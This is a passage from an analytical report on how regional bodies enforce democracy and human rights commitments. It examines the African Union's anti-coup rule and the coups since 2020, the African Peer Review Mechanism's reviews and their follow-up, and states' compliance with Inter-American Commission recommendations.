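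Wobig compared states between 1991 and 2008 and found that those subject to an anti-coup clause were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and that the attempts they did experience were less likely to succeed. The evidence varied widely from case to case, and he concluded that the clauses "show promise if not yet dispositive effect". He also found that governments applied them unusually consistently. After every successful coup since 2000 in a state subject to a clause, the regional body either suspended the state or condemned the coup and withheld suspension only because the new rulers promised early elections.

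Wobig's case studies of coups in Honduras, Mali and Thailand found signs that the plotters had such rules in mind, both in how they justified themselves and in the allies they chose. Singh also cites research finding that, since the end of the Cold War, successful coup leaders have been three times more likely than their predecessors to deny that they carried out a coup, and 45 percent more likely to say that they were taking power only temporarily. The change in language suggests that international opinion matters to them, but it is weaker evidence of restraint, because these leaders still seized power.

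All such comparisons have a selection problem, because states choose whether to join a regional body and whether to accept a clause. If stable democracies are more likely to sign, they will have fewer coups than other states whatever the clause does, and the comparison will overstate the clause's effect. The bias could also run the other way. Wobig cites the argument that leaders of new and fragile democracies have the most to gain from an outside guarantor against their own armies. If those leaders are the most eager to sign, the signatories start with a higher risk of coups, and the comparison will understate the effect. Wobig's case studies avoid part of this problem because they look at what plotters did instead of which states had joined. But they concern coups that happened, so they cannot show how many officers decided against one.

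Africa has less of a selection problem, since almost every state, stable or not, came under the rule at about the same time. Powell, Lasley and Schiel, in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, found a meaningful decline in African coups, with an impact "even more pronounced than the end of the Cold War". They also found that the AU deterred coups no less well in countries over which it had little leverage.

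The result about leverage has two possible explanations. Officers may respect the rule even where the AU has no credible way to punish them, or something other than the AU may have reduced coups regardless of the AU's leverage. For example, Western governments and lenders had begun to condemn coups and cut off money around the time the rule took shape, and many African governments depended heavily on that money.

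Regional comparisons also suggest that the decline in coups had other causes. According to Singh, the world averaged nine coup attempts a year during the Cold War and 3.7 a year in the next three decades, a fall of almost 60 percent. In Africa the fall was only 20 percent. Asia and the Middle East now go years without an attempt, although their main regional bodies, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Gulf Cooperation Council, do not penalize members for coups. Africa is also poorer than those regions, so the comparison does not prove that the AU's rule failed, but it does make it hard to credit democracy clauses with most of the worldwide decline.

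Wobig's data end in 2008 and those of Powell and colleagues in 2014, before the recent series of coups, so both estimates may now be too favorable. Wobig argued that leaders have a personal interest in preventing coups, so if they enforce this rule with only modest results, they are unlikely to do better with human rights agreements that serve their interests less directly.

### Coups since 2020

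Africa had 11 successful military takeovers and five failed attempts from 2020 to mid-December 2025, according to The Conversation's *Coup contagion?* (2025). The successful ones took place in nine countries, about one in six on the continent.

| Country | Coups | AU suspension | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | Lifted in October 2020, reimposed after the second coup, still in force in April 2026 | Assimi Goïta led both coups |
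| Chad | April 2021 | None | Junta leader Mahamat Déby won the 2024 election |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Until January 2026 | Coup leader Mamady Doumbouya won the December 2025 election |
| Sudan | October 2021 | Still in force in April 2026 | Civil war from April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Still in force in April 2026 | The second coup removed the leader of the first |
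| Niger | July 2023 | Still in force in April 2026 | The junta survived a mutiny in August 2026 |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Until April 2025 | Coup leader Brice Oligui Nguema won the April 2025 election |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Still in force in April 2026 | Colonel Michael Randrianirina took over |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Still in force in April 2026 | The new rulers postponed elections to 2028 |

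The AU has mostly kept its promise to suspend members after coups. It suspended eight of the nine, and Singh finds that Zimbabwe in 2017 was the only other exception between 2010 and 2022. The Lomé definition covers only coups against democratically elected governments, but in 2021 the AU also suspended Mali and Sudan after soldiers overthrew unelected governments there.

Chad was the exception in 2021. The army installed the late president's son instead of the constitutional successor, the head of the National Assembly, but the AU did not suspend the country, citing its internal insecurity. Singh calls this reasoning specious, because Mali and Burkina Faso also faced serious insurgencies and were still suspended. Chad's army was an important partner in Western counterterrorism, and the OAS has similarly been reluctant to act against governments that matter to its larger members.

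The later steps of the procedure have worked much less well. None of the eight suspended states came close to electing a new government within six months. The AU readmitted Mali in October 2020, less than two months after its first coup, although the country had only a transitional government, and suspended it again after the second. The AU has readmitted only Gabon and Guinea after an election. Gabon took about 20 months and Guinea more than four years. In principle sanctions should have followed after six months, but the AU has relied mostly on talks. Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation with Member States in Political Transition* (2026) describes the informal meetings that the Peace and Security Council has held with suspended governments since April 2023. The eighteenth round took place in February 2026. *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?*, from the Institute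 for Security Studies, an African research organization, concludes that the AU still struggles to assert its authority over what happens after a coup.

Mali and Guinea-Bissau show the difficulty of enforcing the rule. Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026) reports that AU Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf was in Bamako in July 2026, almost six years after Mali's first coup, trying to bring the country back by diplomacy. In Guinea-Bissau, the soldiers who took over in November 2025 had scheduled elections for 6 December 2026. The Peace and Security Council met on the country in October and called for the release of political prisoners, according to Agence Afrique's *L’UA exhorte les autorités de transition bissau-guinéennes à reconsidérer le report* (2026). On 26 November, a year to the day after the coup, transitional president Horta Inta-A moved the vote to November 2028. Ndong (2026),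 in *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir*, reported that repression was intensifying. Youssouf expressed "deep concern" and asked the authorities to reconsider, according to Xinhua's *AU urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider elections extension* (2026).

The ban on coup leaders standing for election has fared worst. Doumbouya, who overthrew Guinea's president in 2021, officially won 4,594,262 of 5,297,931 votes (87 percent) in December 2025, on a turnout of 81 percent, according to APAnews' *Ecowas lifts sanctions on Guinea*. Africanews' *Guinea* (2026) reported that a civil society group called the election a "charade". The AU Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted the suspension, citing Article 26 of the African Charter, although the ban in Article 25 should have kept him off the ballot. The same had happened in Gabon nine months earlier.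 Egypt had set a precedent when the AU suspended it after the 2013 coup and readmitted it in 2014, once General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi had been elected president.

On this record, coup leaders can expect suspension, followed by readmission if they organize an election and win it. Condemnation and suspension, the parts of the rule that the AU applies most reliably, were already in the non-binding text of 2000. The 2007 treaty added a ban on coup leaders running for election, but the AU has not enforced it against either of the coup leaders whose countries it has readmitted after an election since 2020. Making the rule binding has therefore made little visible difference in this case.

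### Contagion or a weakened rule

Singh argued in 2022 that coups do not spread from country to country, although officials have spoken of an "epidemic" of coups since 2021. The eight countries that had attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were already among those with the most attempts since 1950. They were also in the poorest fifth of the world's economies, and most were neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, both conditions that usually accompany coups. Officers who had plotted coups in West Africa told him they knew about coups abroad but considered them irrelevant to their own plans. He also cites a study of nearly 1.2 million statistical models that found no sign of contagion.

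Singh thinks the international norm against coups is eroding because governments punish coups inconsistently and military rulers can now turn to China, Russia or the Gulf states for support. He considers suspension from the AU a weak penalty because membership brings mainly diplomatic benefits, and no money or military protection.

Heavier penalties have also failed. In 2022 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc with its own rules on democracy, imposed sanctions on Mali after Goïta proposed to delay the return to democracy by five years. The bloc froze Malian state assets, stopped travel and banned much of the trade between its members and Mali. Guinea, itself under military rule, and Mauritania, which is not a member, told Mali they would not enforce the embargo. Meat became more expensive in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. Mali's rulers persuaded many citizens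 to blame ECOWAS and France for their hardship. In July 2022 ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in return for a promise of elections in 2024, which Mali did not hold.

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have since left ECOWAS but not the AU. UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency, lists their withdrawal from ECOWAS among the strains on the region. One likely reason they have stayed in the AU is that suspension affects them so little that they have no reason to leave. This explanation does not hold everywhere, since Nicaragua left the OAS, where the penalty is just as light.

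Other analysts think that plotters learn from abroad, particularly about how the world reacts. According to Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?*, the Sudanese generals who took power in October 2021 may have expected a mild response because Sisi had suffered no meaningful consequences in Egypt. In an interview about Niger's 2023 coup, published by ANCL-RADC, a network of African constitutional lawyers, the speaker thought that the country's own problems made a coup fairly unlikely, but that the odds changed because military rulers nearby had kept power despite international pressure. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organization, found that 2021 brought the most successful coups in Africa since 1999 and the most attempts since 1991, despite the AU's rule.

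These accounts are compatible with most of Singh's evidence. Poverty and past coups can determine which countries are at risk, while weak penalties make an attempt more attractive in those countries. Singh's interviews are a problem for both sides. If officers think only about conditions at home, a coup in a neighboring country will not encourage them, but an AU suspension will not deter them either. The officers interviewed may not have been candid about what influenced them.

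### The Gambia, 2016 to 2017

The Gambia is the best-known case in which neighbors backed the rule with force. Yahya Jammeh took power in a coup in 1994 and ruled for 22 years. He won four elections by margins that Ginsburg, in *Democracies and International Law*, describes as implausibly widening. In December 2016 Jammeh lost to Adama Barrow, conceded, and a week later rejected the result. An incumbent's refusal to hand over power after an election is the fourth situation in the Lomé Declaration.

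The AU announced that it would stop recognizing Jammeh as president when his term expired on 19 January 2017. ECOWAS sent several presidents to persuade him to step down and assembled a military force led by Senegal, which surrounds The Gambia except on the coast. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, the UN Security Council expressed support for ECOWAS's efforts, and troops crossed the border. ECOWAS then paused the advance for final talks. Jammeh left the country on 21 January.

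Jammeh would probably have stayed in office without the threat from Senegal's army, because he held out through six weeks of condemnation and mediation and then left within two days of the troops' arrival. The rule still gave the neighbors an agreed description of what he had done wrong, and it allowed the AU and ECOWAS to treat Barrow as the lawful president before he controlled anything. Without the rule, the intervention would have looked more like an invasion.

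Conditions were also unusually favorable. The country is tiny, its army did not fight, and the winner of the election wanted the intervention. Most of these conditions were missing in Niger in 2023. ECOWAS gave the soldiers who had detained the president a week to reinstate him and threatened to use force. Mali and Burkina Faso declared that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves, and the deadline passed without intervention. The most serious challenge to Niger's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, came from inside the army on 29 August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reported that young soldiers mutinied in the capital and Russian forces intervened.

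### Incumbents who change the rules

Article 23 of the African Charter prohibits both coups and constitutional amendments that prevent a democratic change of government. Guinea had both kinds of breach within two years. In 2020 President Alpha Condé introduced a new constitution that allowed him to run for a third term, and the AU did not suspend the country. In 2021 Doumbouya overthrew him, and the AU suspended Guinea within days.

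The Institute for Security Studies notes that the Peace and Security Council has focused mostly on military rulers in trying to revive its sanctions committee, and has no decisive measures for "coupists disguised as democrats". The institute's *Repositioning the AU PSC* describes incumbents' manipulation of laws, elections and constitutions as the worst form of unconstitutional change. allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising* includes a proposal for the AU and ECOWAS to be as firm in punishing civilian leaders who manipulate the law as they are in punishing soldiers.

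The gap also gives soldiers an excuse. They can present a coup against a president who has rewritten the constitution as a rescue of democracy, and the AU has then punished only the coup. In Guinea-Bissau, the two breaches may have been a single act. The coup of November 2025 halted an election that both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent claimed to have won, and some allege that Embaló staged it to keep the opposition out of power.

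Sanctions and aid from outside the continent might influence incumbents where the AU does not. Corda and Cassani (2026), in *Countering autocratization from the outside*, studied episodes of democratic decline in Africa between 2000 and 2023, including coups, the removal of term limits and the gradual use of law against opponents. Sanctions by Western governments, the European Union and the UN had no significant effect alone, and neither did extra aid to parliaments, election authorities, political parties, independent media and civic groups. Where donors combined sanctions with large increases in such aid, the decline tended to slow or reverse. Donors may have spent more where local resistance already looked promising, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the finding fits the view that penalties work better when someone inside the country can use the pressure.

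Within the AU, the obstacle to suspending presidents who extend their own rule is that member governments make the decision. Leininger (2014), in *A Strong Norm for Democratic Governance in Africa*, recommended that AU bodies become more independent of the member states, but governments still make up the Peace and Security Council. Its 15 members as of March 2026 included Cameroon, Egypt and Uganda (Institute for Security Studies, *PSC Report*, 2026). Cameroon abolished presidential term limits in 2008. Uganda abolished them in 2005 and removed the age limit for presidents in 2017. Egypt amended its constitution in 2019 so that Sisi could stay in office until 2030. Suspending a president for similar changes would set a precedent that other members could use against these three governments, whereas suspending a coup leader protects them.

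## The African Peer Review Mechanism

African leaders launched the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) in March 2003. Its reviewers examine how a country is run and recommend changes while the government is still in office, whereas the African Union's rule against coups applies only once someone has taken or kept power unlawfully. The APRM also provides the regular monitoring that the Inter-American Democratic Charter lacks.

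Membership is voluntary because the founders thought reviews, which open a government to scrutiny by its own citizens and by other governments, were too sensitive to be compulsory (Gruzd and Turianskyi, 2020, *Should All Africa's States Join the APRM?*). The standards come mainly from a declaration on democracy and economic governance that African leaders adopted in Durban in 2002. Governments join by signing a memorandum of understanding. Open Society Foundations' *The African Peer Review Mechanism* (2010) describes it as effectively a treaty, because only states that sign it undergo review. Signatories agree to be reviewed and to report on progress, but no court or authority can make them carry out the recommendations.

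### How a review works

Each country begins by assessing itself. The government names a senior official, usually a minister, as its contact with the APRM. A national council, which should be independent of the government, oversees research based on a questionnaire with 58 questions and 183 indicators. The original questionnaire covered democracy and political governance, economic management, corporate governance, and social and economic development. Research institutes gather the answers through interviews, focus groups and sometimes household surveys. The country also drafts a national program of action to address the problems it has found.

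An outside team then visits. A member of the APRM's panel of eminent persons leads the team, and the other members come from the APRM secretariat in South Africa and from partners such as the African Development Bank. Early visits lasted from 12 days, in Ghana and Rwanda, to almost a month, in Nigeria. The team writes a report, which the government does not control, and attaches any response from the government. The government then revises its program of action in light of the findings.

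The panel member presents the report to the APR Forum, the meeting of participating heads of state and government. The peer review itself takes place there, when the other leaders question the leader of the country under review. The report should be published within six months. After that, the government should send the forum a progress report every year, and the cycle should repeat every three to five years.

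The heads of state also appoint the panel. In January 2010, for example, their forum filled four of the panel's seven seats. The reviewers therefore owe their positions to the leaders whose countries they review, although several reviewers have pressed governments to make the process more open.

Governments and donors share the cost of the national work. *Summary of outcomes of previous conferences on the exchange of information* (2007), a digest of early workshops, advised countries to secure money for the self-assessment before starting it, and to treat donor support as a supplement when carrying out the program of action. Mixed funding can divide control, as in Benin, where the national coordinator answered to the UN Development Programme on finance and to the national council on substance. The coordinator resigned five months into the process. *Assessing the Implications of the APRM's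 Expanded Mandate* (Semela, 2021) reports that the continental secretariat became part of the AU's regular budget only in 2019.

The APRM sets no penalty for governments that ignore their reviews, but two comparable voluntary schemes do penalize noncompliant members. The Open Government Partnership labels them inactive, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining, can suspend or delist them. Gruzd and Turianskyi recommend that the APRM consider similar penalties. In 2016 civil society groups asked for less, proposing only that the APRM temporarily suspend members that had joined but never submitted to review, according to Engineering News' *Civil society pins hopes on summit to revive dying African Peer Review*.

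### Membership, pace and publication

Somalia became the 45th member in February 2026 (Horseed Media, *Somalia joins African Peer Review Mechanism*, 2026), so more than four fifths of the AU's 55 states now belong. Reviews have not kept pace with membership. The table starts from Semela's April 2021 count and adds reviews that countries are known to have completed since, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

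| | April 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 45 |
| Countries with a first full review | 24 | at least 25 (Namibia added) |
| Countries with a second full review | 3 | at least 4 (South Africa added) |
| Countries with a shorter "targeted" review | 5 | at least 7 (Ghana and Zimbabwe added) |

In 2020 Gruzd and Turianskyi counted nine "slow" states, which had joined the mechanism more than ten years earlier but done little to start a review. Cameroon, Gabon and the Republic of Congo had all joined in 2003. Countries that did go through a review seldom kept to the cycle. Uganda and Mozambique each went nine to ten years between their first and second reviews, and South Africa went about 15.

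Publication is often late too. South Africa's first report came out in September 2007, eight months after the heads of state discussed it, which is close to the rule by APRM standards. Namibia's report on youth unemployment took 21 months, from February 2020 to November 2021. A review team visited the country for its full review that same month, and the government launched the resulting report in March 2024, according to allAfrica. The APRM should also present reports to the Pan-African Parliament, an advisory body of the AU. In May 2016 it presented five at once, according to the African Union Commission's *APRM deals decisively with its country reports backlog* (2016). South Africa's report was nine years old by then.

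Senior officials told Gruzd and Turianskyi that elections are often the reason for delay, because the governing party does not want to give the opposition material to use against it. The delay therefore tends to be longest when the report would be most useful to voters. It also suggests that governments expect people to read the reports and publication to hurt them politically.

### Who controls the self-assessment

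Between 2007 and 2010, AfriMAP, a monitoring project of the Open Society Foundations, published local researchers' studies of the process in nine countries. The researchers looked mostly at how each government organized its review and who took part, and much less at whether the findings were right. The studies describe the national councils of seven countries in some detail.

| Country | National council | Control |
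|---|---|---|
| Benin | 97 members, most from civil society | Civil society chair |
| Ghana | 7 people picked for their personal standing | Autonomous, with offices apart from the ministry |
| Kenya | 33 members | Campaigners won seats after lobbying; the chair later lost the post in a dispute with the government |
| Algeria | 100 members, about half from the state | Government supplied staff and offices |
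| Nigeria | 50 members, later 250 | A presidential appointee ran the secretariat |
| Rwanda | 50 members, government-dominated | Finance minister in the chair |
| South Africa | 15 members, 10 from civil society | Minister of public service in the chair |

Civil society's share of seats was a poor measure of a council's independence. Civil society held two thirds of the seats on South Africa's council, yet the overview of the studies ranks it with Rwanda's as the most government-controlled. The minister who chaired the council was also the government's contact for the review and the head of its secretariat. The research institutes had five weeks to process the evidence and draft their reports, and a team led by the presidency's representative changed the text again after the public meeting that was supposed to validate it.

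A recurring complaint in the nine studies is that people who made submissions could not find out whether anyone had used them. Participants in validation meetings usually worked from a summary of the draft. By 2010 only Uganda, which was not among the nine, had published its full self-assessment.

The panel limited some governments' control over their reviews. Marie-Angélique Savané urged Rwanda to widen its national council, Graça Machel helped Kenyan campaigners get onto Kenya's, and the panel rejected the first draft from Mauritius. Outside reviewers with some standing of their own can therefore improve a process that a government would prefer to manage itself. But the panel had no part in what governments did after the report, and several countries dissolved their national councils as soon as the review was over.

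### What governments did with the recommendations

The national program of action turns a review into a set of promises, and independent researchers have long considered it the weakest part of the process. Semela recounts that the UN Economic Commission for Africa called it a "weak link" in 2011. *Evaluating African countries* (Gruzd 2016) describes the programs as unwieldy wish lists, to be funded mostly by donors and only loosely tied to national plans and budgets.

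Some recommendations are dropped even before that stage. According to *Addressing the African Peer Review Mechanism's Programmes of Action*, South Africa and Rwanda ignored most of theirs. This is the closest the literature comes to a count, but it doesn't show how many promised actions governments carried out, and independent figures on that do not seem to exist. In 2016 the APRM secretariat admitted that it lacked the capacity to check countries' programs against the recommendations, and in 2021 Semela called a systematic comparison of the two long overdue. The existing figures come from governments' own progress reports, which some governments have never submitted.

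South Africa's progress reports show that a government's account of its own compliance can be unreliable. The government wrote the first two reports, in 2009 and 2011, without outside input. Turianskyi (2014), in *South Africa's Implementation of the APRM*, found that they often overstated achievements, made sweeping statements without data, and counted the adoption of a policy as a success without assessing whether it had worked. The third report, from 2014, was better researched and more candid. But it still listed progress that other programs had made on problems the review had also raised, and Turianskyi found no visible link between the review and the National Development Plan, the government's main planning document.

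This shows compliance but does not show that the review had an effect. The 2007 practitioners' digest identified this problem early and asked countries to separate actions they had already planned from those that resulted from the review.

*State of Governance in Africa* (2016), a statistical study also by Turianskyi, tried to measure the mechanism's effect on governance as a whole. It compared 17 countries that had completed a review, 17 that had joined without completing one, and 18 non-members, using scores from the Ibrahim Index of African Governance, which rates governments on such things as safety, rights and public services. Joining and completing a review made little difference to a country's score. The data fitted better with the explanation that governments already inclined to reform were more likely to join. The result is not conclusive, because an index this broad could miss a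 real improvement in one field, and many of the reviews were only a few years old.

The reasons for poor follow-up bear on a dispute over why states break their commitments. Chayes and Chayes blame most breaches on unclear duties and weak capacity, while Downs and colleagues blame the burden of keeping a promise. The UN commission found programs that did not fit budget cycles and ministries that could not absorb the work, which supports the first view. *Aligning NPOA with Other Frameworks for National Development* mentions the same lack of capacity, but also heads of state who see the recommendations as criticism of their leadership. Technical help would do little to change that resistance, which fits the second view better, as does the late publication of reports before elections.

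### The warnings in South Africa and Kenya

Supporters and critics of the APRM both cite two reviews that identified serious dangers before they turned into violence.

The heads of state discussed South Africa's report in January 2007, and it was published that September. The report warned of growing hostility toward migrants from other African countries, a finding that President Thabo Mbeki's government disputed. In May 2008, mobs attacked foreigners in Johannesburg and other cities, and more than 60 people died. Only 16 months had passed since the heads of state discussed the report, which left little time for any policy to work.

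The government's reporting after the killings is harder to excuse. Its first progress report appeared eight months later, in January 2009, and according to Turianskyi it still played down xenophobia, as did the second. President Jacob Zuma did not acknowledge until the third report that xenophobia had persisted through all three reporting periods. APRM (2024), South Africa's second review, again lists incidents of xenophobia among its areas of concern, alongside inequality, unemployment and corruption.

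Kenya's report went to the heads of state in mid-2006. It listed ethnic division, land disputes and unfinished constitutional reform among the country's main problems. Including these long-standing grievances was not a prediction of when they would erupt. After the disputed presidential election of December 2007, violence largely along ethnic lines killed more than 1,100 people in about two months. Kenya's rival leaders agreed to share power in February 2008 under AU mediation. Graça Machel, who had been the panel member for Kenya's review, was one of the three mediators. The country adopted a new constitution in 2010.

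Kenya's 2010 constitution is the best candidate for a review recommendation that a government eventually carried out. But Kenyans had campaigned for constitutional reform since the 1990s and had voted down a draft in 2005, so the review adopted an existing demand. The post-election violence and the mediation that followed seem to have forced the change. At most, the review gave the mediators a recent diagnosis of the country's problems, from a process Kenya's own government had taken part in.

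In 2016 Roger Nkodo Dang, then president of the Pan-African Parliament, acknowledged that some crises foreseen in reviews had been "left unaddressed and eventually materialized", though he named no country. He added that the recommendations had then provided a useful framework for resolving the crises and for later reform.

Two successes do not prove that the reviews are good at prediction. The average country report runs to more than 350 pages and covers most of what could go wrong in a country, so some of its warnings will come true. The reviews have also missed problems. Gruzd and Turianskyi consider that the reports on Ethiopia, Rwanda and Sudan neglected or downplayed sensitive issues, and both Ethiopia and Sudan have since had civil wars. Still, the reviewers in South Africa and Kenya identified real dangers when both governments had reasons to ignore them.

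Because nobody had a duty to respond to the reviews, their failure to prevent the violence is weak evidence about the quality of the diagnosis. In January 2018 the AU gave the APRM a formal role as an early warning tool for conflict. This improves the flow of information to the AU's Peace and Security Council, but governments still decide whether to act. Similarly, an outside evaluator can publish a finding about an AI model but cannot delay its release.

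### The case for the reviews

The main defense of the APRM is that it puts frank criticism on the public record, where people inside the country can use it. The AfriMAP studies give this some support. They found that even in Rwanda and Algeria, where open debate was rare, the process created room for discussion that would not otherwise have existed, and some Rwandan civil society representatives said they valued it. All nine countries had at least some national debate that might not have happened without the review.

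The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), which published most of the follow-up research described here, criticized South Africa's first progress report in detail in 2010. By the third report, the government had held consultations in several provinces, added statistics and admitted persistent problems. Outside criticism may have contributed, although the president and the responsible minister had also changed. The reporting improved, but Turianskyi could not tell whether the government's conduct had improved too.

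There is also some evidence that the APRM has influenced policy in Uganda, one of the few countries with two full reviews. Kizito, Tshiyoyo and Mazenda (2025), in *A framework for made in Africa evaluation and influence of the African*, interviewed 35 participants and found that this influence varied from one part of the process to another. Resources, timely reporting and regular use of evaluations in national plans and budgets all affected it. These findings rest on the impressions of people involved in the process, who may overrate it.

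Domestic pressure can hold a government to its promises only if people know the review exists. In South Africa, the country with the most extensive public outreach in the AfriMAP studies, the media and the public ignored the first two progress reports. Turianskyi wrote in 2014 that the APRM remained largely unknown across the continent after 11 years.

### Targeted reviews

The APRM now offers targeted reviews of a single issue or sector. They are quicker and cheaper than a full review, and a country can ask for one before it has had a full review. Early subjects included decentralization in Djibouti, youth unemployment in Namibia and the use of mineral wealth in Senegal. In 2026 the APRM was working on new targeted reviews in Kenya and Seychelles, according to APRM notices.

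A short list of recommendations on one subject should be easier to budget for and to check. But the government can steer the review away from whatever embarrasses it. Zimbabwe joined in 2020, and its targeted review covered only economic governance and management, according to NewsDay's *Mnangagwa launches APRM*. That scope leaves out elections, courts and civil liberties. Semela warns against letting targeted reviews replace full ones, as do Gruzd and Turianskyi.

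Namibia has the longest follow-up record. Its review recommended more vocational training and a single body to coordinate youth programs and pool money from several ministries. The heads of state discussed the report in February 2020, and the government launched it in November 2021, according to Civic264's *Targeted Review on Youth Unemployment in Namibia Key Highlights*. The first progress report reached the forum in February 2026. It covered the four years from December 2021 to December 2025, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, although the rules call for annual reports.

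Youth unemployment in Namibia fell from 46 percent in 2018 to 44.4 percent in 2023, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation. Little of that can be credited to the review, because the change is small, the starting figure predates the review, and the later one comes only two years after its launch. The progress report is again the government's own account. On this evidence, targeted reviews are narrower than full reviews, but their follow-up is no faster and no more independent. Namibia's first progress report on its full review is due at the forum in February 2027, more than five years after the review team's visit, according to Windhoek Observer's *APRM Council to focus on youth and reforms*.

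## Human rights declarations in the Americas and Southeast Asia

In the Americas, anyone can start an examination of a state by filing a complaint, even if the state has ratified no regional human rights treaty. The African Peer Review Mechanism, by contrast, examines only countries whose governments have volunteered.

The American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man was non-binding when the founding conference of the OAS adopted it in Bogotá in 1948. The Human Rights Declaration that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in 2012 is also non-binding. The two differ mainly in who oversees them. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) has seven independent experts who rule on complaints, while the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR) is made up of government appointees who decide by consensus. The regions also differ in other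 ways, since ASEAN's members include one-party states and an absolute monarchy, so the two commissions do not explain all of the difference in results.

### How the American Declaration gained legal weight

In 1945 governments in the Americas wanted to adopt a list of rights as a treaty, but by 1948 they had settled for a declaration. A year later, a committee of OAS jurists confirmed that the declaration created no contractual obligation.

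Forty years later, Colombia asked the region's human rights court whether it could interpret the Declaration. Uruguay argued that the text was binding, while Venezuela argued that it created only political or moral obligations. The United States called it a statement of "basic moral principles and broad political commitments" that lacked the precision of a legal text.

In *Advisory Opinion OC-10/89* (1989), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights agreed that the Declaration is not a treaty, because states did not approve it as one. But it held that the Declaration's status depends on the inter-American system as it stands now, whatever governments believed in 1948. The OAS's founding treaty refers to fundamental rights without listing them, and it set up the IACHR to protect them. The Commission's statute, which the OAS General Assembly approved in 1979, defines those rights as the ones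 in the American Convention on Human Rights for states that have joined it, and as the ones in the Declaration for other members. The General Assembly had also referred to members' "obligation" to carry out their commitments under the Declaration. The Court concluded that members had in effect agreed to read the Declaration into the founding treaty, so the Declaration is a source of international obligations for all of them.

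Here a non-binding text gained legal force through interpretation. No government signed anything new, and the evidence of consent came from resolutions and a statute that governments may have approved without expecting this result. The United States objected that imposing duties by "reinterpretation" of a non-binding text would undermine the way states make law. In requesting an opinion on the Democratic Charter, Guatemala is asking the same court to do something similar. One drawback of this route is that a government that fears such an outcome has a reason to insist on vaguer wording in the next declaration.

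### How often states follow the Commission's recommendations

The IACHR first checks a complaint, then decides whether it can hear the case, and then rules on the merits. In 2025 the Commission reviewed 2,771 petitions and opened only 533, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If the Commission finds a violation, it recommends remedies such as compensation, a new investigation or a change in the law. It can send the case to the Court if the state accepts the Court's jurisdiction. Otherwise it can publish its report and follow up each year.

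The recommendations are not binding, and the follow-up on them is an unusually long compliance record for soft law. The table shows the Commission's ratings of all its published reports under follow-up. The first two rows come from *The System of Petitions and Cases, Friendly Settlements, and Precautionary Measures*, a chapter of the IACHR's 2023 annual report. The 2025 counts are calculated from percentages, and one report that year had no rating.

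| Year | Reports | Full compliance | Partial | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 109 | 9 (8%) | 82 (75%) | 18 (17%) |
| 2022 | 139 | 11 (8%) | 95 (68%) | 33 (24%) |
| 2024 | 146 | 12 (8%) | 94 (64%) | 40 (27%) |
| 2025 | 156 | 13 (8%) | 98 (63%) | 44 (28%) |

The share of fully implemented reports has stayed at 8 percent for years. The pending share has risen partly because new reports are added faster than states finish dealing with old ones.

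"Partial" covers everything from a single step to near completion, so the 2023 figures for individual measures are more informative. The IACHR was actively following 64 cases that year, which contained 380 recommendations and compliance agreement clauses. States had fully carried out 81 of these (21 percent) and made some progress on another 105, while 190 were pending. The Commission recorded outright non-compliance with the other four.

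A commitment can be recorded as fully met when little has changed. Chile agreed to a legislative initiative to take common crimes by soldiers out of the military courts, and the Commission marked the clause as fully met after the lower house passed the bill but before the Senate had. Another measure in the same case was substantial. A court sentenced a man to seven years in prison for killing Edmundo Alex Lemun Saavedra, whose death was the subject of the complaint.

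These figures measure compliance but do not show whether the recommendations caused it. A prosecution or payment that comes years after a recommendation may also be partly due to local lawyers, a new government or a domestic court.

### The United States

The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it, so the Commission assesses its conduct against the Declaration. These cases cannot go on to the Court because the United States does not accept the Court's jurisdiction.

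The Commission's 2023 case list contains 43 reports on the United States, more than on any other country. The ratings below, counted by state, exclude a large group of Peruvian cases that the Commission has not rated.

| | Reports | Full compliance | Partial | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 1 (2%) | 20 (47%) | 22 (51%) |
| All other states | 97 | 10 (10%) | 75 (77%) | 12 (12%) |

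The gap probably overstates how much worse the United States behaves than other states. When a state under the Court's jurisdiction ignores a report, the Commission can send the case to the Court instead of publishing the report, so some of the worst failures by other states never reach this list. Thirteen of the 22 pending US reports also date from 2020 or 2021, so the United States had little time to act on them. Nine of the 29 older US reports (31 percent) were pending, which is still well above the figure for other states.

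About three quarters of the US reports concern death sentences, and a case can be rated partially compliant even though the prisoner was executed. Four of the 20 partial ratings are for the cases of Shaka Sankofa, Douglas Christopher Thomas, Napoleon Beazley and Toronto Patterson. Texas and Virginia executed all four between 2000 and 2002 for murders committed at 17. The ratings probably reflect the US Supreme Court's 2005 ban on executions for crimes committed under the age of 18.

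The only full rating went to the case of Michael Domingues, whom Nevada sentenced to death for murders he committed at 16. The Commission recorded his case as resolved in its annual report for 2005, the year of the same Supreme Court ruling. The Court based its decision on the US Constitution and treated foreign opinion only as confirmation, so Domingues would very likely have left death row without the Commission.

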